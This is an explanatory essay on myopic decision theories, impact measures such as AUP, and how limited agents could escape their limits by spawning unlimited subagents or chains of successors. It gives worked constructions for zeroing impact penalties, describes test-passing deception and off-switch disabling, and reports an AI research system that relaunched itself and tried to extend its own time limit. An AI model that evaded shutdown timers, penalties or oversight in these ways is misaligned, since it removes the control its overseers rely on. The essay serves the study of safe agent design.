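*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that the trouble comes from agents being too clever, and proposes giving them a "dumb decision theory" instead. An agent with such a theory would have five properties:

1. It always defects against copies of itself. It also takes both boxes in *Newcomb's problem*, where an accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave alone an open box with $1,000.
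2. It cheats on *acausal trades*, in which agents that cannot affect each other cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. It can't bind itself in advance.
3. It never doubts which instance it is.
4. It never accepts a *counterfactual mugging*, which asks it to pay for a benefit in a situation that didn't come about. In the essay's example, an agent can take 1 point, or lose 1 point to give its predecessor 10. It might pay if it suspects that the predecessor would otherwise never have let it exist.
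5. It never turns itself into an agent without these properties, and never creates one.

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. An agent that follows it presses the button, because nothing it does can change what its predecessor did. According to the essay, such an agent has the first, second and fourth properties and may have the third.

It lacks the fifth because building or rewriting an agent has effects of its own. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself the day before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it. If it stays as it is, the predictor will leave the closed box empty and the agent will get $1,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, it will get $1,000,000. Causal decision theory recommends the rewrite because the rewrite causes the predictor to fill the box. For the same reason, a causal agent that can send a delegate to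 face the predictor will send one that takes only the closed box. So an agent that is dumb in the required way can still have good reason to make a delegate that isn't.

A discount factor of 0 prevents some of this. An instance in the button game gains nothing from leaving behind a successor that refrains, because the benefit comes after the instance's own episode. But a discount factor of 0 doesn't prevent delegation when the delegate can bring back the million within the current step.

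One reader compared the five properties with current training methods. Common methods reinforce single actions, so in suitable training environments they should teach a reward-seeking model to defect against its copies and refuse counterfactual muggings. The reader thought the fifth property hard to guarantee, because long-term values seem likely to dominate in a model that reasons for long enough. Another reader expected that giving an agent a dumb decision theory would be about as hard as giving it good goals.

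### LCDT

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes one such rule, Lonely Causal Decision Theory. The agent starts with a causal diagram of its situation, in which arrows run from each decision to whatever it affects. Before choosing, the agent follows every path from its own decision to a decision by any other agent and deletes the last arrow on each. It treats its own future decisions as if other agents made them. It replaces the deleted influence with a fixed guess about how the others will act, then picks the action with the best remaining effects. It can still learn an accurate model of the world, because it deletes the arrows only while deciding.

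One of the essay's tests is about deception. Suppose a forgetful agent goes through one test and then one real deployment, and can't tell which it is in. Defecting in the test earns 1 point and ends the run. Cooperating in the test earns nothing and leads to deployment, where defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns none. An agent that defects with probability d at both stages expects

d + 4d(1 − d)

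points, which is highest at d = 5/8. It therefore gets through the test undetected three times in eight. An LCDT agent always defects. It believes that nothing it does in the test will affect the overseer's decision, so only the deployment stage matters to its choice, and there defecting pays. The designers then see the bad behaviour in testing, where they can correct it.

An LCDT agent believes it can't influence anyone, so it can't do much of what people want from an assistant. It wouldn't ask somebody to open a door, because it expects the request to make no difference. If its reward comes from a person's approval, it has no reason to prefer one action over another. The essay therefore suggests using LCDT agents mainly to simulate people's reasoning, which doesn't require influencing anybody.

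LCDT also doesn't rule out long-term plans. An agent can start a paperclip factory, expecting that its later self will probably carry on, as long as its action can lead to the result without influencing another agent's decision. If the agent's fixed guess were instead that it would do nothing from the next moment on, it would have no reason to start, but it also couldn't gather information or think a problem through in stages.

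The rule makes an agent indifferent to changing itself, because it treats its later self's decisions as beyond its influence and so sees nothing to gain from rewriting itself. According to the essay, it should then leave itself alone, since that takes the least effort. But the same indifference means it will accept any side effect on itself. A commenter worried that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume that its later self would do the same work regardless. A defender of the proposal answered that the agent would also do this in training, where developers could notice and correct it.

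How an LCDT agent treats agents that don't exist yet depends largely on how its diagram represents them. Suppose it is deciding whether to start a folding program. If the diagram marks the program's choices as an agent's decisions, the LCDT agent deletes the arrow leading to them and sees no benefit in starting the program. If the diagram shows the program as plain machinery, the LCDT agent deletes no arrow and starts the program whenever that helps with the folding. According to the essay, all its guarantees depend on labelling the agents correctly. Even a human could lose the protection if the diagram described them as a collection of nerve cells.

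An LCDT agent wouldn't set out to create another agent in order to influence its choices. But as one commenter on the essay pointed out, it might improve a useful program step by step until the program became an agent, and nothing in its goal would make it avoid that. He wrote that complete indifference to influencing something seems incompatible with reliably avoiding its creation. He suggested a numbered series of LCDT agents, each recognising its influence only on agents with higher numbers, but doubted that this would work. LCDT therefore removes the motive to create delegates in order to steer their decisions, but it doesn't stop an agent from creating them for other reasons or by accident.

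### Rewards from far away

Another comment on LCDT describes an attack by an outsider, who could run 1,000 simulated copies of an agent and reward each copy for a certain action. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 instances, it will choose that action even if a copy's reward is only slightly more than a thousandth of what its real developers offer for the alternative. LCDT does not prevent this, because a simple program can hand out the rewards without any other agent making a decision. A discount factor of 0 does not prevent it either, because a copy would get its reward immediately.

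Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this question in February 2026 in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* A *reward-seeker* is a model whose own aim is to get high reward. Such a model might respond to rewards from people other than its developers, although people usually assume it won't. Somebody might promise to run simulated copies of the model with different rewards, or to reinforce today's actions long afterwards. Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give the model, but they can't stop others from making competing offers.

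So far this is a worry about how such a model might reason. In the loan experiment with MONA, a language model learned to prepare for a reward one step later when training passed that reward back to the earlier step. Models can also take later rounds into account when a prompt describes them, as the reasoning models did in the coin game with a $1 budget. We can't tell from either result whether a model would give up a reward from its developers for one it could only infer from an argument about simulations or future training.

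Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that want high reinforcement for each individual action, a narrower aim than reward over a whole episode. They would be just as useful in ordinary work, and their narrower aim might make them less likely to try to take over. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) points out that models with such modest aims are often easy to satisfy, so another AI or a person could recruit them more easily. An ambitious long-term goal might also arise by chance in a single instance and spread to others through shared memory, even if the developers reset each instance after its episode.

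## How a delegate escapes its maker's limits

An agent can obey its own limit and still defeat the purpose of the limit by starting another agent that has none. The argument that limited agents will tend to do this has four premises:

1. The limit counts only what the agent itself does.
2. The agent can set another agent going.
3. The agent's goal credits results whoever brings them about.
4. A delegate without the limit delivers more before the deadline than the agent could deliver by itself.

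If all four conditions hold, the agent scores higher by starting a delegate without limits than by working alone. The limit then restrains only the original agent, which no longer matters much.

### The premises in the laundry room

The timer on the wall socket makes the first premise true because it cuts power to only one robot. A shutdown timer in the robot's goal also makes it true, because it takes away 200 points if the robot is still running but none if a helper is. A switch that cut power to the whole house would also stop a helper in the next room, but it wouldn't stop a program on a distant computer.

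The second premise can hold even for a robot with two arms, a pile of shirts and ten minutes. It can't build another robot in that time, but it may only need to press the start button on the neighbour's robot or, if it has network access, start a program somewhere else. It could also ask a person for help. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of creating a subagent. To make the premise false, designers would have to cut the robot off from everything and everyone that could work for it, not just take away its tools for making machines.

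Whether the third premise holds depends on the robot's goal. If the goal is to score points for each shirt the robot folds itself, a helper's shirts earn it nothing, and the helper may even lower its score by emptying the basket. If the goal is for a camera to count as many folded shirts as possible, the helper's shirts are as good as the robot's own. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects most goals to refer to the AI itself. Rewarding an AI whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little, so designers reward it for the paperclips it makes itself, and the goals it learns from those rewards will probably refer to itself too.

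That is plausible for a worldwide count of paperclips. But a camera above one table can also provide a good training signal if the robot trains alone, because every folded shirt there is the robot's own work. A robot that wants to fold shirts and one that wants shirts to be folded would get the same score, and nobody could tell them apart until a second robot was present. Software tests also score the result, not who produced it. When 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, the program's tests passed or failed regardless of which copy had written the code.

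The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the robot folds one shirt a minute, needs *b* minutes to start a helper that folds *m* shirts a minute, and then folds alongside it. Together they fold (1 + m)(10 − b) shirts before the deadline, compared with ten for the robot alone, so starting the helper pays if

m > b/(10 − b).

If starting a helper takes two minutes, the helper is worthwhile as long as it is more than a quarter as fast as the robot. If starting it takes nine minutes, it has to be more than nine times as fast, and if starting it takes ten, no helper is fast enough.

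This calculation gives the robot a reason to start a helper, but not a reason to make it unlimited. An agent's motive for leaving its delegate unlimited depends on the kind of limit. If the only limit is a deadline, the robot gains nothing by removing it from the helper, because a helper that stops at the tenth minute folds as many shirts before the deadline as one that runs forever. Removing limits on speed, computing or spending can help the robot, because a helper without them can fold more shirts in the same ten minutes.

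### Indifference

An agent with a deadline has no reason to make the successors it creates time-limited too. For example, a robot that cares only about the next ten minutes doesn't care whether its helper keeps running after that. Readers raised this objection to the shutdown timer soon after its publication in 2022.

Small differences in effort will decide what an indifferent agent does. If writing a stopping time into the helper's program takes half a minute, the robot leaves it out, because including it would mean at least half a shirt less gets folded. If the helper comes with a timer that takes half a minute to remove, the robot leaves the timer in. How much danger this creates depends on which delegates are easiest to start. A washing machine stops by itself at the end of its cycle, but a program that folds whatever is in the basket may never stop, and it is shorter than one that stops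 at ten past nine.

Indifference is a weak motive, since even a slight reward for including the timer would change the robot's choice. It also needs the fewest assumptions, because the robot doesn't have to see any advantage in an unlimited delegate, or even think about what the delegate will do after the deadline.

### Gain

An agent may also do better by dropping the limit. One reader objected to Linsefors's penalty on time by writing "Create a subagent and turn yourself off". Under her formula, U(T) − λT, the agent in the earlier illustration lost 0.01 an hour and stopped after about 23 hours, when the state of the world was rated 0.9, for a score of 0.67.

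Suppose the agent can instead spend one hour building a delegate that will almost certainly finish the job, and that U rates the world by how well it is likely to turn out. U might then rate a world with this delegate at 0.95. The agent scores 0.94 if it builds the delegate and switches off at once. The penalty was meant to keep the agent's work short, but it gives the agent a reason to build a delegate that works for longer.

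The same reader suggested rewarding only past achievements. If the agent switches off after an hour, the delegate has achieved nothing yet, so the agent scores −0.01 and would do better to work by itself. But the agent can stay on while the delegate works. If the delegate is ten times as fast as its maker, the best plan is to spend an hour building it and stop 4.6 hours later, when U has reached 0.99. That scores about 0.93, far above 0.67. Rewarding only past achievements therefore removes the reason to switch off early, but the agent still gains from having a delegate whose time isn't penalized. Once the agent stops, its score doesn't depend on whether the delegate stops too.

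A cap on computing gives an agent the same kind of reason to delegate. An agent limited to one second of thinking per decision would benefit from a delegate that can think for an hour on another computer, if it can start one and read its answer. An agent that doubts its off-switch will work might want a lasting delegate as insurance, as described in the discussion of deadlines.

### Trade

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raised a case in which the robot wants its delegate to last. Other agents may help the robot now in return for resources they want next year. If the robot has no such resources to offer, it can build an AI that will run for a long time and seize them, and promise them to another agent that helps it fold the laundry today. The shutdown timer's inventor agreed that the timer does nothing to counter this incentive.

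An indifferent robot might build a lasting delegate by accident, but this robot does so deliberately, because it is selling the delegate and one that stopped after ten minutes would be worthless to the buyer. Reducing the robot's own interest in the future doesn't help either, because the buyer still wants a delegate that lasts.

For the trade to work, the buyer has to plan far ahead but also be able to help within minutes. The robot has to build, in less than ten minutes, an AI that can gather resources for years. The buyer also has to believe that this AI will pay, even though the robot will be off by then and won't care whether it does. If an AI that only looked as if it would pay took less to build, the robot would prefer to build that one, so a careful buyer would insist on inspecting the AI. How much the robot can earn this way depends on how well the buyer can predict the future.

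This is far-fetched for a laundry robot, but an agent that manages a company's purchases could make a similar trade without building anything, by signing a ten-year contract in return for a discount this week. Another reader suggested that the trade might not need a buyer who plans far ahead. Many agents with short, overlapping deadlines could trade with one another, each giving up something that would be useful only after its own deadline. The network might then seek power over the long term even though none of its members did.

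### A penalty on changes in power

The most exact version of the escape argument is about a different kind of limit, the *impact measure*, which is a formula that penalises an agent for how much it changes the world or its own abilities. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced one of the best-known, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). AUP is based on the idea that an agent that gains power becomes better at achieving many different goals, including goals it doesn't have.

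In addition to the reward for the task, the designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, such as points for watering plants or stacking books. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could collect from Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only Rᵢ. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for action a is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

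where the sums run over all the auxiliary rewards. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty. For example, if the laundry robot could collect 10 points from the auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, but 13 after ordering a second pair of arms, ordering them costs it 0.3λ. Damaging its own arm so that it could collect only 7 points would cost the same. Counting changes in both directions, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), helps to avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

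The auxiliary rewards do not have to describe anything that people value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that even randomly generated ones produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds. This makes AUP attractive as a limit, because designers can restrain an agent's power without first working out what people want.

But each Qᵢ measures what *the agent* could achieve, so AUP is a per-agent limit, even though it is about power instead of time or money.

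### Armstrong's two buttons

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) shows how a subagent gets around such a penalty. His agent moves one square per turn on a grid, and its task is to get a blue button pressed. The first press earns 1 point, discounted by γ for every turn of delay. The only auxiliary reward is 1 point for the first time any robot steps on a red button. The agent starts eight turns away from the red button, so its ability to earn the auxiliary reward is γ⁸. In the simplest version of the penalty, the agent loses points whenever this ability rises above γ⁸, the level it would have had if it had never acted.

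A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine turns but passes close to the red one. If the penalty is heavy, the agent instead takes a winding 28-turn route that never brings it closer to the red button than where it started. At γ = 0.95, pressing the blue button after 28 turns is worth about 0.24 points.

The agent can also build a subagent from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. If building takes five turns, the subagent presses the blue button on the fourteenth turn, and the agent earns about 0.49 points. This plan beats the winding route whenever building takes fewer than 19 turns.

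The subagent passes right beside the red button, but the agent isn't penalized, because the penalty depends on how soon the agent could get the button pressed if it tried. The agent is still eight turns away, and the subagent isn't going to press it.

For this to work, the agent has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed when the agent shouted "Go south!", the agent could get the red button pressed in a single turn. Its ability would rise from γ⁸ to γ, and it would incur the penalty. An obedient subagent is an extension of the agent, so the penalty covers it. The subagent escapes the limit only because it doesn't take orders, which makes the result worse for safety.

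Designers might want to count the subagent's abilities as well, but then they would have to define a subagent, and in this example even a boulder rolling down the corridor could do the subagent's job.

### Building the subagent without a penalty

AUP as first published compares each action with doing nothing for one step. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing from then on. Its action is then always the same as the one in the comparison, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

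Only building the subagent could still incur a penalty. Armstrong's agent assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for its first two turns and act freely after that, and then attaches the legs. Throughout the construction, the agent could have reached the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability never changed.

Looking several turns ahead doesn't necessarily help. Designers could compare what would happen if the agent followed some fixed policy for the next few turns, but the agent can then program the subagent to protect the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows that policy, and to do as it likes as soon as the agent departs from it. This fails if the policy is to do nothing, because the agent really does nothing, so the subagent can't tell the imagined case from the real one and remains under some restrictions.

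In another of Armstrong's examples, the subagent gains much more. An agent walks along a corridor lined with devices that would permanently let it teleport anywhere. The auxiliary reward is for reaching a place only a teleporting robot can reach, so the penalty makes the agent zigzag to keep its distance from the devices. It then builds a subagent, which walks straight to the nearest device and can teleport anywhere from then on. The agent itself never gains this ability, which the designers wanted to keep from it.

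### Which limits a subagent undermines

Armstrong's general rule is that a subagent doesn't undermine a requirement to preserve an ability, but strongly undermines a ban on gaining one. If the agent must keep an ability at a constant level, a subagent allows the ability to rise but not to fall. The rule applies when the limit is measured against a world in which the agent never acted.

The reason is short enough to give in full. Let v(π, ρ) be the auxiliary reward that results when the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The agent has programmed the subagent to react to its own behaviour in a certain way, so the subagent's policy is some function σ(π) of the agent's. The ability that the penalty measures is

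the maximum of v(π, σ(π)) over all π,

while the ability of the two together is

the maximum of v(π, ρ) over all π and ρ.

The agent and subagent together have at least as much ability as the measured amount, because every combination available to the agent is also available to the pair. If the measured ability satisfies a rule against losing abilities, the pair's ability must satisfy it too. But a low measured ability doesn't limit what the pair could do, because the agent can keep the measured ability low by programming the subagent not to help.

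A variant of the grid tests a rule against losing abilities. The agent can now give the subagent legs only by giving up its own. If it does, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys it, since it could then order the subagent to press the button, but it can't set the subagent free without being penalized.

When the penalty applies to changes in both directions, the subagent must be obedient enough to preserve the agent's ability but too slow to increase it. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but carries a bank card. In the grid, the subagent could stay within eight squares of the red button and promise to press it exactly eight turns after the agent asks, though the agent never does.

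Armstrong's results for different penalties are as follows:

| What the agent pays for | Comparison with doing nothing for one step | Comparison with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever could cause them | Subagent escapes | Subagent doesn't escape |
| Loss of the agent's abilities | Subagent escapes | Subagent doesn't escape |
| Gain in the agent's abilities | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes |

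The subagent still can't bring about the auxiliary reward. If the red button lay in the middle of the short corridor, the agent could get it pressed by waiting for the subagent to walk over it. The penalty would rise with every step, so the subagent would have to take the long way round. The penalty was meant to keep the agent from being able to achieve the auxiliary reward, but now it only keeps the subagent from achieving it. This gives little protection if the auxiliary rewards are random goals chosen only to detect power, because the subagent can gather as much power as it likes as long as it doesn't use it to pursue them.

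A penalty on changes in the world also covers changes made by a subagent. One such penalty compares billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, with their values in a world without the agent. If a subagent moves the stock exchange, the agent is penalized as much as if it had done so itself. The designers still have to choose features that capture the harms they care about. Naiff and Goel add that letting an agent gain power has the indirect effect of weakening rules against losing abilities, because a powerful enough agent can change the world a great deal and keep all its old abilities.

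An agent can exploit the loophole without a subagent. If it could make itself unable to turn while it walks, it could take the short corridor without a penalty, because it would have no way to turn towards the red button. Armstrong's general claim is that an agent can evade any penalty on its future options by restricting its own future actions. A subagent just lets it choose those restrictions very precisely.

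Armstrong constructed these cases by hand, so they prove that an escape is possible but don't show that a trained agent would find one. With many auxiliary rewards, a subagent would have to keep many abilities steady at once, though a capable subagent can help with this balancing. The subagent also doesn't have to reduce the penalty to zero, because the agent prefers using it if that gives a better combination of reward and penalty than doing the work itself.

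A better choice of λ doesn't close the loophole, since any multiple of a zero penalty is zero. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the Q values with other possible scores, which might detect a subagent that AUP misses. But a limit on a long-run rate offers less protection against a single irreversible event, such as releasing a subagent that doesn't follow orders.

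### Turner's reply

In Armstrong's example, the agent becomes much better at its own task while its ability to press the red button stays the same. In 2020, Alex Turner, first author on both the AUP paper and the power-seeking theorems, proposed a revised measure. Its main change is to use the task reward R in place of the auxiliary rewards. Agents seek power because it helps them achieve their own goals, and a measure based on R counts any gain in the agent's ability to achieve R.

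Let V(s) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect to collect from R, starting in state s. The revised penalty for action a is

λ × max(V after a − V after ∅, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)),

where "V after a" is the expected value of V in the next state. The formula differs from the original in three other ways:

- It leaves out the reward for the present step, so the agent may collect that freely.
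- It ignores decreases in ability, because a cautious plan may involve giving up opportunities.
- It divides by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Otherwise the penalty might almost vanish for an agent that is already so powerful that each further gain looks small.

In a grid world where an agent can disable its off-switch before finishing a task, the original AUP agent disabled it at any penalty weight λ up to 1. According to Turner, the revised agent does so only at values up to 0.125, so a much lighter penalty is enough to stop it.

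The revision seems to defeat the subagent too. To keep the penalty at zero, a subagent would have to keep V from rising, which means preventing the agent from getting any better at its own task. The agent would then have no reason to build the subagent.

Armstrong found a way around this as well. The penalty is still zero whenever the agent does nothing, so the agent only has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent. It programs the subagent so that finishing it now is worth exactly as much as finishing it a turn later. Suppose a subagent that starts work immediately is worth 10 points, and each turn of delay multiplies this by 0.9. If the agent finishes the subagent this turn, the subagent first spends a turn holding the agent back and then starts work, so the next state is worth 9 points. If the agent pauses, it needs another turn to finish, but the subagent then starts work without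 delay, so the next state is also worth 9 points. V is the same after building as after doing nothing, so the penalty is zero.

So the reply works against subagents that exploit a difference between the auxiliary rewards and the task, but not against those that exploit the comparison with doing nothing. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine the measure. He didn't think this ruled out the approach, because people had said several times before that AUP had failed, and each problem had turned out to have a solution. That record is only weak evidence that this problem can be solved too, since it survived all his improvements, and Turner accepted that this suggests it is harder than the others.

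Holtman's interlock on expected utility is less vulnerable to this trick because it uses a fixed maximum instead of a comparison with doing nothing. In the example, a plan to build the subagent is worth about 9 points before the agent has finished building it, so a maximum of 5 would already have stopped the agent.

### What a delegate costs its maker

The simplest objection to the escape argument is that a limited agent may not have enough time to build a capable delegate. A laundry robot that would need a day to build a helper won't begin if its deadline is sooner. A deadline can therefore prevent delegation, but only if the agent has no quick way to get a delegate. Starting a second copy of a program, for example, may take seconds.

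A quick copy may still be limited, though. If the agent's goal contains a fixed deadline, such as ten past nine, an exact copy has the same deadline. If the goal allows ten minutes from the start, each copy gets its own ten minutes. If the limit is a timer on a socket or a cap on an account, it doesn't apply to a copy that runs elsewhere. To remove a limit in its goal, an agent has to edit the copy, which takes more time and skill than copying. This favours limits in the goal, provided that training has really put them there.

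A second drawback is that the delegate may not share its maker's goals. Salib argues that an AI considering building a more capable AI faces the same danger that people face from AI. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger system to collect steel. The stronger system starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on, then destroys the maker when the maker tries to disable it.

Giving the delegate the same goal may not help. If the maker wants paperclips that it makes itself, a delegate with a copy of that goal will want to make its own, and the two will compete for steel. Sharing the maker's reward function may not help either, because the maker may not care about the reward. Training may have taught it to value bending metal, which usually led to paperclips. The delegate, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. It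 would produce more paperclips than its maker, but the maker would regard it as a dangerous failure because it wanted bent metal. To pass on its real goal, the maker would first have to find it among billions of parameters, which is also one of the main obstacles to aligning AI.

Salib thinks AIs will probably recognise this risk before they can improve themselves, and will be able to improve themselves before they can align the improved versions. If so, a capable AI would put off building a stronger one until it had solved the alignment problem.

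Critics replied that an AI can gain a lot without building a stronger successor. It could run more copies of itself and delete them when they finish, or train narrow systems to do specific tasks for it. Salib accepts that exact copies would have identical goals, though these goals could still make them rivals, and he warns that large groups of agents, such as companies and governments, often act against the goals of their members. But his argument is mainly about delegates that are *more capable* than their makers, and a less capable delegate can also escape a limit if the limit doesn't apply to it. A simple folding program with no stopping time could run all night, even though it couldn't plot against the laundry robot.

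Salib's objection is also weakest for agents with the tightest limits on what they care about. Suppose a delegate has a 1% chance per hour of turning on its maker. A maker that cares about the next month, or 720 hours, faces a 99.9% chance of betrayal, so it has good reason not to build the delegate. For a maker that cares only about the next ten minutes, the risk is about 0.17%, which a small gain would outweigh. The threat of destruction matters even less to an agent that plans to switch itself off anyway. In some of Armstrong's constructions, the subagent cripples the agent with the agent's help.

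An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes needs its delegate to behave only for that long. It might limit the delegate to protect itself, which would also give its designers the limit they wanted, but self-protection gives it no reason to restrict what the delegate does after the ten minutes are over.

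## Endless chains of limited agents

A delegate can have the same limit as the agent that started it and still defeat the limit's purpose. Suppose every agent may run for one hour and starts one successor as its hour ends. The work then never stops. After a year, 8,760 agents have each run for an hour, and an inspector who checked them one by one would find no violation.

If each agent starts two successors, the number of agents doubles every hour, just as the laundry robots doubled every ten minutes in the earlier example. After 24 generations, about 16.8 million (2²⁴) agents are running, and the earlier generations have together done more than 1,900 years of work. Halving the time limit makes this worse. Agents that run for thirty minutes but still start two successors go through 48 generations in a day, which would give about 280 trillion agents.

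Hardware would run out long before that. A company with room for 10,000 agents would be full after 14 hours of doubling. The growth would then stop, but the chain could carry on, because each agent that finishes makes room for another.

### How many successors each agent leaves

Starting a successor doesn't always work, so it helps to consider the average number of working successors that each agent leaves, m. After n generations, the expected number of agents is mⁿ. If m is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected number of agents that ever run, including the first, is

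1/(1 − m).

A chain in which each agent tries to start one successor and succeeds 99% of the time has 100 members on average. If each agent runs for an hour, the chain lasts a little over four days on average.

Suppose instead that each agent tries to start two successors, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. At p = 0.45, m is 0.9 and the chain has ten members on average. At p = 0.6, m is 1.2 and the chain has a 56% chance of never dying out, as long as there is room for new agents. A fairly small increase in reliability can therefore make an endless chain possible.

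These formulas don't include how long each agent runs. A time limit reduces m only if it leaves an agent too little time to start a successor, and starting a program can take less than a second. A depth limit, which caps the number of handovers in a row, would end the chain directly.

The AI Scientist, a research system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produced a simple chain of this kind in 2024. It used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. In one run, it edited its experiment script so that the script started itself again. Each new process launched another, and they piled up until somebody stopped them by hand. In another run, the experiments took too long, and the system tried to extend the time limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and the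 relaunch may have been an ordinary programming mistake, but a mistake is enough to start a chain.

### Leaving the button to the next agent

A chain can also run forever without getting anything done. The best-known example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agents that rewrite or replace themselves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. To approve a successor, an agent needs some reason to trust the successor's reasoning, and the wrong kind of trust leads to endless postponement.

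Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a certain button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It reasons as follows:

1. If it doesn't press now, the agent at the next step will either press or decide not to.
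2. The next agent will decide not to press only if it has an argument that the button will still be pressed later.
3. The next agent's arguments can be trusted.
4. So somebody will press the button either way, and it is fine not to press it now.

Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. Their agent hands the choice to its own future self, but the paradox applies equally to a series of separate agents. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that building a successor that shares your goals is not deeply different from making sure your own goals stay the same.

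Fallenstein and Soares's agent presses its button by default and accepts an alternative only with a proof that it is at least as good. A press is worth 1 point whenever it comes, so the agent gains nothing by waiting, unlike the agent with a moving horizon, which kept putting off its press for a slightly larger reward. But the argument seems to show that doing nothing also leads to a press and so is also worth 1 point, which means the agent may accept doing nothing.

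This reasoning is mistaken because each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's, and no agent's confidence depends on an actual press. A proof by induction needs a starting case, which this reasoning lacks.

### How far an agent can trust its successor

Step 3 is harder to justify than it looks. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If an agent's theory includes the assumption that everything the theory proves is true, then it proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, including that the agent doesn't need to do anything about the button.

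If the agent drops the assumption, it can't prove that leaving the button unpressed is just as good, so it presses. But it can't justify an obviously safe change to its own code either, because it can't show that the new version's proofs will be reliable. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, named after the logician Martin Löb. Demski and Garrabrant describe a narrow path between this obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

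One partial solution is a countdown. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each theory after it, T₁, T₂ and so on, add the assumption that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor using T₆, which can trust one using T₅. After seven handovers, the current agent uses T₀ and can't justify another handover, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because it allows only seven rewrites, but that limit is an advantage for designers who want chains to end.

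An endless series of theories, each trusting the next, brings the problem back. Yudkowsky (2013) presents a "Procrastination Theorem" by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in such a series includes basic arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then none of the theories is true of the ordinary counting numbers. They can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than any number one could reach by counting. In such a system, "somebody presses the button at some step" can be true because of a press at one of the extra steps, which no agent ever reaches.

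*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead gives all its agents the same formal system but requires each to meet a different standard before it may act. The standards appear to get stricter along the chain, which allows the first agent to activate a second, the second to activate a third, and so on. But the numbers that set the standards have no definite values, so in practice all the standards are equivalent.

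Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs an endless series of sound theories. Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, which is a weaker guarantee than proving it sound. Fallenstein and Soares explain that this is enough for claims that something holds at every moment, such as "for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t". It is not enough for "somebody will eventually press the button", because however long nobody has pressed it, somebody still might. With this method, agents in an endless chain can trust one another's proofs that something will never happen, but not their proofs that something eventually will.

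### What a horizon or a discount factor changes

Discounting removes the paradox in its simplest form. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a press now is worth 1 point and a press at the next step is worth 0.99, so doing nothing is no longer as good as pressing. Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to allow an endless series of justified rewrites. Rewards in the far future carry so little weight that an agent can compare two plans over longer and longer finite stretches of time. This makes the comparison the kind of claim that successors can be trusted to prove.

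Agents may still postpone pressing for a while if it loses them points. Suppose an agent loses 0.05 points by pressing and the others lose nothing. Pressing now is worth 0.95 points, while a press by another agent j steps later is worth 0.99ʲ, so waiting is better only if another agent will press within five steps. The agents can all wait in vain only if some of them wrongly expect such a press, and they can find that out after five steps.

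Now suppose there is no discounting and pressing has no downside, but all the agents know that step 24 is the last. The agent at step 24 can't leave the button to anybody, so it presses. The 23 agents before it can all leave the job to that agent, so the button may not get pressed until the last step. If each handover has a 1% chance of failing, waiting until then works only about 79% of the time, so an agent that takes this risk into account presses immediately. In an endless chain, too, any doubt about the successors makes pressing now the better choice, as long as the downside of pressing is smaller than the expected loss from relying on them.

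A finite horizon helps only if the agent knows about it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that can either tap a whole reservoir of reward or maintain it for another step. If the agent believes it has unlimited time, it never taps the reservoir and keeps giving up reward to maintain it. A time limit imposed without the agent's knowledge would stop this agent before it had collected anything.

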